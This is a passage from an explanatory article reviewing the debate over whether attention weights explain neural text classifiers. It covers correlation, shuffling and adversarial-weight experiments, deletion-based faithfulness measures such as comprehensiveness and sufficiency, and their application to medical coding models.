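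In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion for text. They trained LSTMs and transformers to classify film reviews and news posts, and varied how sparse the attention was. On one collection of film reviews, sparser attention agreed less with gradient-based scores for the input words. Their explanation is that a few large weights pick out a few hidden vectors, but each vector can contain information from many words. They also suggest that sparsity may increase this mixing, but their measurements give little support. In five of six comparisons, the hidden vectors depended on slightly fewer words with sparsemax than with softmax. Gradients are also an imperfect standard, and Meister and colleagues mention an earlier study by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention did improve explanations.

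More recent work makes the attention inside language models sparse as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, describes a method that researchers have used to fine-tune a language model. It penalises the number of attention connections while keeping the model's predictions about as accurate as before. If fewer connections carry information between words, each hidden vector may stay closer to its own word, which would address the main objection of Meister and colleagues. Sparse weights in the final label attention layer cannot do this, because the layers below have already mixed information from different words.

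## The argument over whether attention is explanation

Every highlighting rule, including sparse attention, starts from the attention weights, so a highlight can only be as good as those weights. In 2019 researchers began to test whether attention weights explain what a classifier does, and they disagreed. Most of the tests used models similar to LAAT, with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network such as a bidirectional LSTM.

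### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that faithful attention weights should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

The researchers trained models on seven two-class tasks, such as separating positive from negative film reviews, posts about hockey from posts about baseball, and discharge summaries with a diabetes code from those without one. They also tested question answering and comparing sentence pairs. For every word, they computed two scores besides its attention weight. The gradient score measures how strongly the output responds to the word while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out score measures how much the output changes when they delete the word and run the model again.

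They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation, and 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70 per cent of the pairs. The table shows the average τ between attention and the other scores for texts of one class in each task. The last column is for a model in which each word's vector is independent of the other words.

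| Task and class | Average tokens | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, positive | 19 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews, positive | 179 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| News articles, business | 36 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Sports posts, hockey | 115 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Discharge summaries, diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
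| Discharge summaries, chronic anemia | 2,188 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

For the LSTM, attention agreed modestly with gradient and leave-one-out scores. Those two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. Noise in the ranking of irrelevant words is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the low values, because it would also affect the other two scores. Jain and Wallace acknowledge, however, that attention might agree well with the other scores on the few most important words.

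The high values in the last column result partly from the model's design. If the model processes each word separately and the attention weights stay fixed, a word's gradient score is its attention weight multiplied by a factor that depends only on the word. The low values for the LSTM are more informative. Jain and Wallace suspect they arise because the LSTM mixes information from different words before the model computes the weights.

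This test assumes that gradient and leave-one-out scores are close enough to the truth to serve as a standard, although Jain and Wallace say they don't regard these scores as ground truth. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reports an objection by Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among a range of explanation methods. Low agreement between two methods shows that they measure different things, but not which is wrong.

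### Different weights with the same prediction

To test the other property, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden vectors of each text fixed and shuffled its attention weights 100 times. In many texts the output barely changed, even when a single word had originally received a large weight. For example, the model gave one film review a 0.01 probability of being positive and put a high attention weight on "waste". Shuffling the weights typically changed that probability by only 0.006.

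For each text, the researchers also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and still gave a probability of 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and 0.69 for sets that put all their weight on different words. Swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 between two words gives 0.37. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69.

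Diabetes was an exception because, when the model predicted it, shuffling the weights changed the output considerably, and the search did not easily find very different weights that preserved the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words indicate diabetes almost on their own, so the model has to attend to them. When the model predicted no diabetes, very different weights often gave the same output.

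Such alternatives are easy to find because many sets of weights can give the same weighted average of the tokens' polarity scores. Suppose the LSTM gives "waste" and "was" the same polarity score of −4.6, and the offset is zero. All the attention can then move from one word to the other while the probability stays at 0.01. The limit of 0.01 also allows large changes in the output score when a model is confident. For example, the score can fall from −5 to −8 while the probability falls by only 0.006.

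The experiment depends on the assumptions that attention explains a prediction only if different attention would have changed the prediction, and that the attention weights can be changed without changing the rest of the model.

### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019) set a lower standard in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asking only whether attention weights rank the hidden vectors correctly and ignoring how information from the words had reached those vectors. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the model's predicted label changed. They tested models on Yahoo questions labeled by topic and three collections of reviews labeled by rating, each with five or ten classes.

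Some of Serrano and Smith's models combine words into sentence vectors, then compute attention over the sentences. In these models, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random sentence. When the random sentence mattered more, the difference was nearly always small. These results are evidence in favour of attention, and they are milder than some later summaries suggest. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), for example, says Serrano and Smith found that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused "catastrophic failures".

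However, neither removal changed the label in 84 to 90 per cent of the texts, even though these models usually weighted ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence often appears in several places. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

They therefore removed the vectors one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Attention often did better than a random order, but usually worse than ranking the vectors by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In all 16 combinations of data and model in which the vectors depended on surrounding words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

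Neither ranking gave short explanations in models that applied attention to single tokens after a recurrent network. The predicted label often stayed the same until most of the tokens had been removed, and in several comparisons the median share removed was at or near 100 per cent. The number of removals partly reflects repetition in the text, since even a perfect ranking needs many removals if the evidence appears many times. The comparison between rankings is therefore better evidence against attention than the number of removals.

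The labels changed much sooner when a convolution combined each word only with its near neighbours, and sooner still when the model didn't combine words at all. In the models that didn't combine words, attention performed about as well as the gradient order or better. On Amazon reviews, even the worst ranking required removing more than half of the tokens in only 12.4 per cent of the texts. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that much of the problem comes from the layers below the attention.

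### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. The attention layer and the rest of a model are trained together, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the layer's output separately for each text. Their results showed that other weights would give the same prediction, but not that any trained model would compute those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and applied them to LSTMs.

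They began by training models with equal attention weights for all tokens. If such a model does just as well, attention is unnecessary for the task, and changing the weights reveals little about attention in general. On the two topic tasks, equal weights lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, so they left both tasks out of the later tests. One of the two was the hockey and baseball task, where Jain and Wallace had found the weakest correlations. On the diabetes task, F1 fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

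Next, they trained each model eight times from different random starting values to see how much the weights vary in ordinary training. The weights were similar each time for film-review sentences but varied widely for notes without diabetes, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for such notes less remarkable. The variation is also a warning for users, because two models trained in the same way could highlight different words in the same note.

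The third test used a simple model that processes each word separately. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave it fixed attention weights from an LSTM during training and testing, and checked whether the weights helped it classify the texts.

For the last test, they trained an entire second LSTM, the adversary, to imitate the predictions of the original while using different attention weights. Training minimised

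difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on different attention. Unlike the search by Jain and Wallace, this requires a single set of parameters that works for all texts. The table gives F1 scores, and the last two rows use the same adversary.

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
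|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

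On full film reviews, the adversary in the table classified as accurately as the original model, although its attention diverged from the original's by 0.62 on average, close to the maximum of 0.69. On diabetes, a milder adversary reached a divergence of 0.41 without losing accuracy, but raising the divergence to 0.65 lowered F1 to 0.690. The weights were thus easy to change without losing accuracy in some tasks and harder in others. Overall, the trained adversaries lost more accuracy in imitating the original model than expected from the separate search on each text.

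The LSTM's ordinary weights improved the simple model on all four tasks, but the adversary's weights made it much worse on the film reviews than equal weights did. This is probably because the adversary's recurrent network can move information to whichever positions receive attention, while the simple model has only the words at those positions. The adversary's weights worked well on the anemia task, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to the skewed data and a few telling words that are hard to avoid.

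Ordinary attention therefore tends to give more weight to words that are informative on their own. This is good evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words. The weights also come from a network that has processed the whole text, so they could pass some information about the context to the simple model.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention is explanation depends on what "explanation" means. If an explanation only has to be plausible, alternative weights don't count against attention, and researchers should ask people to judge the highlights. If it has to be the one faithful account of how the words led to the prediction, the adversaries are a reason for caution.

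### Whether several explanations can be equally valid

Jain and Wallace treat two sets of attention weights that produce the same output as competing explanations. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that researchers offer attention as one of several possible explanations, so finding another doesn't make it false.

In the earlier example of a note that mentions "hypertension" twice, moving attention from one mention to the other would not change the probability of I10. If the user wants enough evidence to justify the code, highlighting either mention is a valid answer, but the user would be wrong to conclude that the other mention played no part. Jain and Wallace accept that a text may contain several sufficient explanations. They would want the model to highlight all of them, but grant that others may be satisfied with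 one.

The case of "was" and "waste" is different, because attention on "was" can replace attention on "waste" only if the LSTM has already put information about the rest of the review into the hidden vector at "was". The word itself gives a reader no reason to consider the review negative. So two sets of weights that produce the same output aren't always two valid explanations. One way to tell these cases apart is to delete words and rerun the whole model, since a single remaining mention of "hypertension" could support the code, but "was" alone could not support a negative label.

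*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods that assign scores to parts of an input, calls this an identification problem, since different weights can produce the same output. That alone is a weak objection, because a trained model computes only one set of attention weights for a given text, and that set describes how it averaged the vectors. Similarly, if someone gets 10 by adding 3 and 7, those numbers are the correct account of the total, even though 4 and 6 would also give 10. The shuffling experiment raises a stronger objection. If almost any order of the weights gives the same output, giving "waste" the highest weight made little difference to the prediction.

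### Whether to use attention at all

Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone would choose attention when saliency methods exist specifically to measure how much each input word mattered. These methods, which include computing gradients and removing words, usually cover the whole computation from the words to the output, whereas attention covers one step. Convenience is a weak argument for attention, since a gradient takes one line of code and one additional pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients, because those researchers could simply use the gradients.

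The argument is strong if the goal is to find the words that mattered, but the alternatives have faults too. Bastings and Filippova mention that removing a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone. Chaszczewicz describes an experiment on image classifiers in which researchers replaced the trained parameters with random ones or trained the models on random labels. Only two of the saliency methods fully passed these checks, and many of the others still produced similar and sensible-looking pictures. Later work showed that such failures can depend on the model and task, so they don't prove that a method is useless everywhere. A developer who replaces attention with gradients still has to test the result.

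In a reply that Bastings and Filippova discuss, Vashishth and colleagues object that the dispute concentrated on tasks where attention matters least. Setting all attention weights equal greatly reduces machine translation quality, whereas random weights hardly affect the classification of single texts. The objection fairly limits how far the 2019 results apply, but it doesn't defend highlights in text classifiers, because those are the models that did poorly.

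Other researchers have tried to make attention a better explanation. Mohankumar and colleagues found that the hidden vectors of an LSTM are often very similar, which would explain why shuffling the attention weights has so little effect. When they trained a model to keep its vectors different, removing the vectors with high attention weights changed its decisions more easily. Training can also make attention misleading, because a model can learn to give a word little attention while still relying on it.

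Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, give a more favourable account of ordinary attention. They ranked the hidden vectors in each text by attention weight and grouped vectors of the same rank across texts. They then measured each group's mutual information with the model's output, meaning how much the vectors reveal about that output. With a bidirectional LSTM and the attention formula that LAAT uses, groups with higher attention consistently tended to contain more information about the output, but the order was unreliable when the weights were nearly equal.

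This result supports using attention only to find informative hidden vectors, not to identify the words that the information came from. Because the measurement pools many texts, it also cannot confirm the highlight in any single text.

### The test on clinical notes

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the experiments on hospital records. The models had to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, complications after hip or knee surgery, and which of 25 conditions a patient had.

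Adding attention to the LSTM improved its predictions, raising AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) by 8 to 13 points. But the attention weights agreed only modestly with gradients, and the researchers could usually find different weights that left the prediction unchanged.

Another test replaced the learned weights with weights from logistic regression, computed by applying softmax to the absolute values of the words' coefficients. One version used the replacement weights only after training, while another used them during training too. All columns except the first show AUC.

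| Task | τ with gradients, LSTM | Learned attention | Replaced after training | Replaced during training | Logistic regression alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
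| 25 conditions | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The first column gives τ for the positive class, except in the last row, where it covers all cases.

The replacement weights often differed considerably from the learned ones, yet most of the AUC values were close. This suggests that an LSTM needs some weighting that favours relevant words, but not the particular one it learns. However, for the 25 conditions, replacing the weights after training lowered another measure, which puts more emphasis on finding the positive cases, from 0.58 to 0.48.

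Jain and colleagues conclude that treating attention weights as explanations is unwarranted for clinical notes. This conclusion needs some qualification for medical coding, because the evidence for a diagnosis code is often a phrase such as "type 2 diabetes", which leaves the model fewer other words to attend to than when it predicts readmission. A note rarely establishes in one passage that a patient will return to hospital, so the evidence for readmission may consist of many weak signs.

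### How far the results apply to label-wise attention

The task with 25 conditions looks similar to medical coding, but the model used one set of attention weights for all 25, so its attention was not label-wise.

The diabetes classifier of Jain and Wallace is a closer match because its attention weights serve only one code, which in effect makes it a label-wise model with a single label. Its results support attention as explanation more than most of the others do. When the classifier predicted diabetes, the weights mattered to the output and were hard to replace without changing the prediction. The weights were easy to replace when it predicted no diabetes, and they also varied between training runs. Software that highlights words only for assigned codes would therefore show the more meaningful weights.

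One exception among the tested tasks gives little reason to trust highlights across thousands of codes. Some codes' names appear almost word for word in the notes, while other codes depend on laboratory values, drugs and the course of treatment. Each code's weights could behave differently, so a developer should test a label-wise model code by code.

Separate weights for each label make a highlight specific to a code, but they also make alternative weights easier to find. An alternative set for one code has to preserve only the weighted average of that code's polarity scores, while a set shared by 25 labels would have to preserve 25 such averages at once.

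With label-wise attention, a developer can use each hidden vector's contribution instead of its attention weight, but the layers below have still mixed information from different words into that vector. Serrano and Smith's results suggest that this mixing should matter less in CAML, whose convolution covers ten words, than in LAAT, whose LSTM reads the whole note. PLM-ICD uses a transformer, which none of the 2019 experiments included. Later deletion tests by Li and colleagues at least show that the three models respond differently when their most-attended tokens are removed.

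Developers of coding models have often relied on examples instead. *TransICD* (2021) shows a discharge summary in which the words "urinary tract infection" have high attention for the code with the same name, while "coronary artery" has more attention for the code for a heart operation. The paper infers that the model's reasoning is highly correlated with what a person would look for. The example shows that the highlights are plausible and specific to each code. It doesn't answer the 2019 objections, because the highlights would look the same even if other weights could have produced the same predictions.

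### Work from 2025 and 2026

The dispute is unresolved. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra's survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), whose current version covers work up to 2025, still treats it as open. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) also treats it as open, and proposes building attention weights into established explanation methods instead of displaying them directly.

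Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed a method of this kind for language models, called AT2. It gives the best recent answer to the question of why anyone should use attention. Some of a language model's attention heads are much better than others at indicating which parts of a text influenced an answer. AT2 therefore learns a coefficient for each head:

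score of a token = Σ (coefficient of the head × attention weight in that head)

The sum runs over all heads in all layers. To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and made 32 versions of each, hiding a random half of the input in each version. They chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how these removals changed the probability of the model's answer. This takes about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times, but afterwards the same coefficients work for new texts.

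In tests on summarisation and question answering, AT2 predicted the effects of removing words or sentences better than gradients did. It was also faster, taking less than half the time of one ordinary run of the model. It performed about as well as methods that run the model at least 32 times for every new text. The result weakens Bastings and Filippova's argument that attention has no advantage over gradients, but it doesn't justify using ordinary attention highlights as explanations. AT2's scores are accurate because the researchers fitted them to the measured effects of removing text. Without that step, the attention weights were unreliable, and simply averaging them over the heads worked poorly in some models, including Phi-3.5-mini. A classifier with a single set of weights per label also has no heads to choose from.

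*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images. It uses the attention in each head to predict what would happen if the model could not attend to a region of the image. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads gives 1,152 numbers per region.

Other researchers change the attention directly. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that most earlier evidence came from encoder classifiers, and examines language models that process text from left to right. Its experiments first confirm that an intervention has moved 16 to 24 per cent of the attention, then check whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. This is a better test than a correlation because the researchers state in advance what should happen if attention matters.

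Developers of new models still use simpler versions of the 2019 tests to defend their highlights. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) adopts Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that attention offers one explanation among others, and checks how predictions about legal cases change without the most-attended sentences. *CVTA* (2026) presents a model that predicts measurements over time. Its test sets the weights of the three most-attended or three least-attended variables to zero and rescales the rest. Removing the least-attended variables had almost no effect, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful. That conclusion is too strong, because Serrano and Smith also found that inputs with high weights usually mattered more than others, yet gradients ranked the inputs' importance better than attention weights did.

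## Testing whether the highlighted words moved the decision

Changing the attention weights, as in *CVTA*, tests hidden vectors rather than words. To test a highlighted word, a developer has to edit the text and rerun the whole classifier.

### Removing the words, keeping only the words

For a label that the classifier has assigned, the test goes as follows:

1. Fix the highlighting rule and record the label's probability for the whole text.
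2. Delete the highlighted tokens, run the classifier again and record the drop.
3. Keep only the highlighted tokens, run it again and record the drop.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with many random spans of the same length.
5. Repeat everything for other highlight sizes and other texts.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets for testing explanations, call the two drops comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

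comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the highlighted tokens)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(highlighted tokens alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the highlighted words took away something the classifier had used. For sufficiency, a low value is better, since it means that the highlighted words are nearly enough by themselves to produce the decision.

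In this invented example, a hospital note has 200 tokens. The software highlights ten adjacent tokens for I10, and the developer draws 50 random spans of ten tokens.

| Text given to the classifier | Probability of I10 | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Whole note | 0.92 | |
| Without the highlighted span | 0.55 | 0.37 (comprehensiveness) |
| Highlighted span alone | 0.80 | 0.12 (sufficiency) |
| Without a random span (average) | 0.90 | 0.02 |
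| Random span alone (average) | 0.15 | 0.77 |

The highlighted span did far better than the average random span on both measures. To see whether luck could explain this, the developer counts the random spans that did at least as well. If one of the 50 lowered the probability by 0.37 or more, the p-value is (1 + 1)/(50 + 1), or about 0.04. But the probability without the highlighted words is 0.55, still above a decision threshold of 0.5, so the classifier would assign I10 anyway.

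The two measures can also disagree. If the note repeats the diagnosis elsewhere, deleting one mention changes little, but that mention alone may be enough for the model to assign the code. High comprehensiveness with poor sufficiency suggests that the highlighted words affect the decision only in combination with other words. Negative comprehensiveness means that the label became more probable without the highlighted words, as when attention highlights "no" for the label "chest pain".

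The developer should also record the output score, because a probability close to one may barely move when the score falls a long way.

The random spans should match the highlight in both length and arrangement. If the highlight is a single ten-token phrase, removing ten scattered tokens can damage ten sentences, which would make the highlight's effect look weak by comparison.

DeYoung and colleagues averaged both measures over five sizes, from the top 1 per cent of tokens to the top 50 per cent. In a note of 2,000 tokens, 1 per cent is 20 tokens, so a test on hospital notes needs smaller sizes too. The table shows some of their results for models with a single attention layer on top of BERT (an early transformer) and an LSTM.

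| Task | Compr., attention | Compr., gradients | Compr., LIME | Compr., random | Suff., attention | Suff., random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.330 |
| Checking claims | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Reading questions | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 | 0.052 | 0.081 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.583 | 0.487 |

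Attention clearly beat random words only on the film reviews. On the sentence pairs, the words with the most attention were less sufficient than random ones. Without the random column, a comprehensiveness of 0.105 might have looked like a modest success. LIME had the best comprehensiveness throughout, but the test suits it because LIME also works by altering the text.

Raw comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores are useful for comparing highlighting methods on one classifier, but not for comparing classifiers. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) examined small artificial models whose correct word scores are known. Even with perfectly faithful word scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were better on a model that relied on fewer inputs.

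A poor result can also mean that the test is not sensitive enough. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) addresses this by using cases with a known answer. It takes sentences that contain exactly one positive or negative word, since a second could preserve the sentiment, and deletes that word. Removing a positive word should make the sentence less positive, and a test that can't detect this change will not detect a faithful explanation either. A developer of medical coding software could do the same with notes that mention a diagnosis once.

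Some other tests are too easy to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists a test of whether the scores of all inputs add up to the change in output from a baseline, and notes that methods whose scores add up by design pass it trivially. The contributions of hidden vectors in a label-attention model would pass for the same reason.

### Changing the label, the seed and the name

The words highlighted for I10 should be specific to that code. A developer can check this by comparing them with the words highlighted for a code the classifier rejected, for example an ankle fracture. If the words are the same, the software is highlighting words that get high attention scores for any label, such as section headings or attention sinks. LEAM always fails this check because it uses one set of attention weights for all labels.

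Comparing labels is a stricter test when it uses deletion. In the invented example, removing the highlighted span lowered the probability of I10 by 0.37. If it also lowered the probability of an unrelated code in the same note by 0.35, the deletion probably damaged the note as a whole. A similar drop for a closely related code is weaker evidence of damage, because "hypertension" is proper evidence for "Hypertensive heart disease" as well. In a single-label classifier, the probabilities sum to one, so the developer should compare the scores before the softmax.

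The next check is to train the classifier again from different random starting values. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) did this with four transformers and four datasets in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. The two versions of each model differed only in the starting values of the layers above the pretrained transformer, and they agreed on the vast majority of predictions. For texts where they agreed, the researchers took the top-scoring 25 per cent of tokens from each version and divided the number that appeared in both sets by the number that appeared in at least one. Identical sets would score 1 and random ones about 0.14. The averages for four scoring methods, none of them attention, ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, so the two versions shared roughly three quarters of their top tokens.

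The evidence on how much seeds matter is mixed. *SEAT* (2022) found ordinary attention weights unstable across seeds, and Wiegreffe and Pinter saw large variation on some tasks but not others. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) reports that new starting values had a limited effect on its word scores, though the effect was larger in long sentences, which is a concern for hospital notes.

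A highlight that changes with the seed may still be faithful, because the two classifiers may reach the same code in different ways, and each highlight may describe its own classifier correctly. But such a highlight doesn't support conclusions about the task or the patient. A coder should not conclude that a phrase is the important evidence for a code if a retrained copy would have highlighted a different one.

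Zafar and colleagues also kept one trained model's transformer but gave the layers above it random weights. Deleting words in the order given by any of the four methods still changed this model's predictions sooner than deleting words at random. They conclude that a deletion test needs an untrained model as a further baseline. The methods may still be faithful to this model, because an explanation can be faithful to a model that has learned nothing. But for the same reason, doing better than random deletion is only weak evidence that a classifier learned something sensible.

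Renaming a label is informative only if the classifier takes label names as input, as GLiClass and prompted language models do but CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD do not. The developer replaces "hypertension" with a synonym such as "high blood pressure". If the prediction stays the same but the highlighted words change, the highlight depends more on the name's wording than on its meaning. If the prediction changes too, the classifier itself handles one of the names badly, and the highlight may accurately reflect that.

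Such failures are common enough to expect. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) changed the label names for Reddit posts that respond to misinformation, while keeping the models and the correct answers the same. The effect on accuracy differed between topics. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) varied only the wording of the labels. A model trained on several wordings per label did better with unfamiliar ordinary words, but not with abbreviations or opaque codes. A developer who uses "I10" as a label name therefore can't assume that the model links the code to its meaning.

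The developer then replaces the label's name with a meaningless word. The label's probability should fall towards that of an irrelevant label, and the highlight should become less focused. If neither happens, something other than the name is producing the score, perhaps the label's position in the list or an accompanying definition. Changing the name and the definition separately would show the effect of each. *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (2026) cites work by Azizi and colleagues, who found that names can influence decisions more than definitions do.

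### The shortened text may be unlike any training text

Bastings and Filippova warned that a prediction may change merely because the altered text is unlike the training data. In the experiments in *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024), ordinary removal sometimes scored completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that when editing the input lowers a trained model's output, the edit caused the drop, because nothing else changed. They object that the size of the drop may not reflect what the model learned from data, which is what users expect importance scores to show. Suppose a model has learned to classify single words as positive or negative, and the test replaces each word with a mask token, a placeholder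 for a missing word. Every altered input is then the same lone mask, which never occurred in training. The model's output for it depends largely on starting values and training settings, and so does every importance score computed from that output.

For long notes, the objection is much stronger against sufficiency than against comprehensiveness. Removing five tokens from a 2,000-token note leaves it recognisable as a note, but keeping only those five does not.

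How the words are removed also matters. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens in five ways and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least when they used a mask token or blocked all attention to the removed tokens. Deleting the tokens and closing the gap was up to 4.7 points worse than the best method. Averaging over plausible replacements from a language model, which sounds more natural, was regularly more than 10 points worse.

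One response is to retrain on shortened inputs so that they are no longer strange to the model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) removes the supposedly important parts of each input, trains new models on what is left and measures their accuracy. But this tests the new models rather than the one that produced the highlights. If the evidence appears several times, accuracy may not fall until every copy is gone. The pattern of gaps can also reveal the correct label, as Zheng and colleagues point out.

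Another reply is to train the model on altered inputs before testing it. For every training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with most of its tokens removed at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, and accuracy on shortened texts rose by up to 22.9 points. Comprehensiveness scores fell on every dataset, by as much as 24 points for one search method. This suggests that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the earlier scores, though the new models may also have become better at using the remaining evidence.

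Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) refined the procedure in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. During training, they masked anywhere from none to all of the tokens in half of each batch, and left the other half intact to preserve accuracy on unmasked text. They used a statistical test to compare the model's internal vectors for a masked text with those for randomly masked validation texts, and so detect whether the text was still unlike those the model was trained on. They also recomputed the word scores after each round of masking, because a second mention of a diagnosis may become important once the first is masked.

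Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the classifier on randomly masked text and never removed a larger share of the text than they had masked in training. To check their measure, they took a good explanation method and made it worse in steps, so they knew the correct ranking of the versions. Their measure recovered that ranking better than earlier measures.

The most demanding version of this reply comes from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, hold that a removal test is valid only if the model's training covered the altered inputs that the test uses. They add a condition called agreement:

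|observed change − change predicted by the scores| ≤ a fixed tolerance

This is a stricter test than the comparison with random spans, because a word's score must predict the size of its effect. The proposal's model, Steerling-8B, learns language by restoring masked tokens, so it is already trained to treat a mask as a missing word. It came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. The proposal therefore looks practical for a new model, but it does not help with a classifier already in use.

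In medical coding, if a note has only one line of evidence for a code, masking that line during training leaves a note that is still labeled with the code. The classifier then learns to guess the code from indirect signs, such as other diagnoses. Such guesses are reasonable when the text is incomplete, but coders would not want the classifier to rely on them, so the developer should check how the extra training changes the codes assigned to complete notes.

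### ICE: deletion, replacement and chance

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, argue that an audit should examine how the classifier behaves as deployed, and that a fine-tuned copy cannot show this. They therefore leave the model unchanged, alter the text in two ways, and compare each result with chance.

They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-2, LFM2, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek. The four English datasets contain film-review sentences, full film reviews, pairs of sentences to compare and news articles to sort by topic. For each of 500 texts per dataset, they kept the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest attention or gradient scores. They either deleted the other tokens or replaced them with tokens from other texts, leaving out words that would give away a label. With s for the score of the predicted label, the share of the prediction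 that survives is

(s(altered text) − s(empty text)) / (s(whole text) − s(empty text))

In one example, the text "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" scores 0.78 for "positive" and an empty text scores 0.50, a difference of 0.28. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which preserves 79 per cent of that difference. When replacement words fill the gaps, the score is 0.61, which preserves only 39 per cent.

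The win rate is the percentage of 50 random token sets, each the same size as the highlighted set, that do worse than the highlighted set, so a win rate of 50% is chance. The table gives attention's win rates in four of the models, with deletion first and replacement second.

| Model | Review sentences | Full reviews | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
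| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
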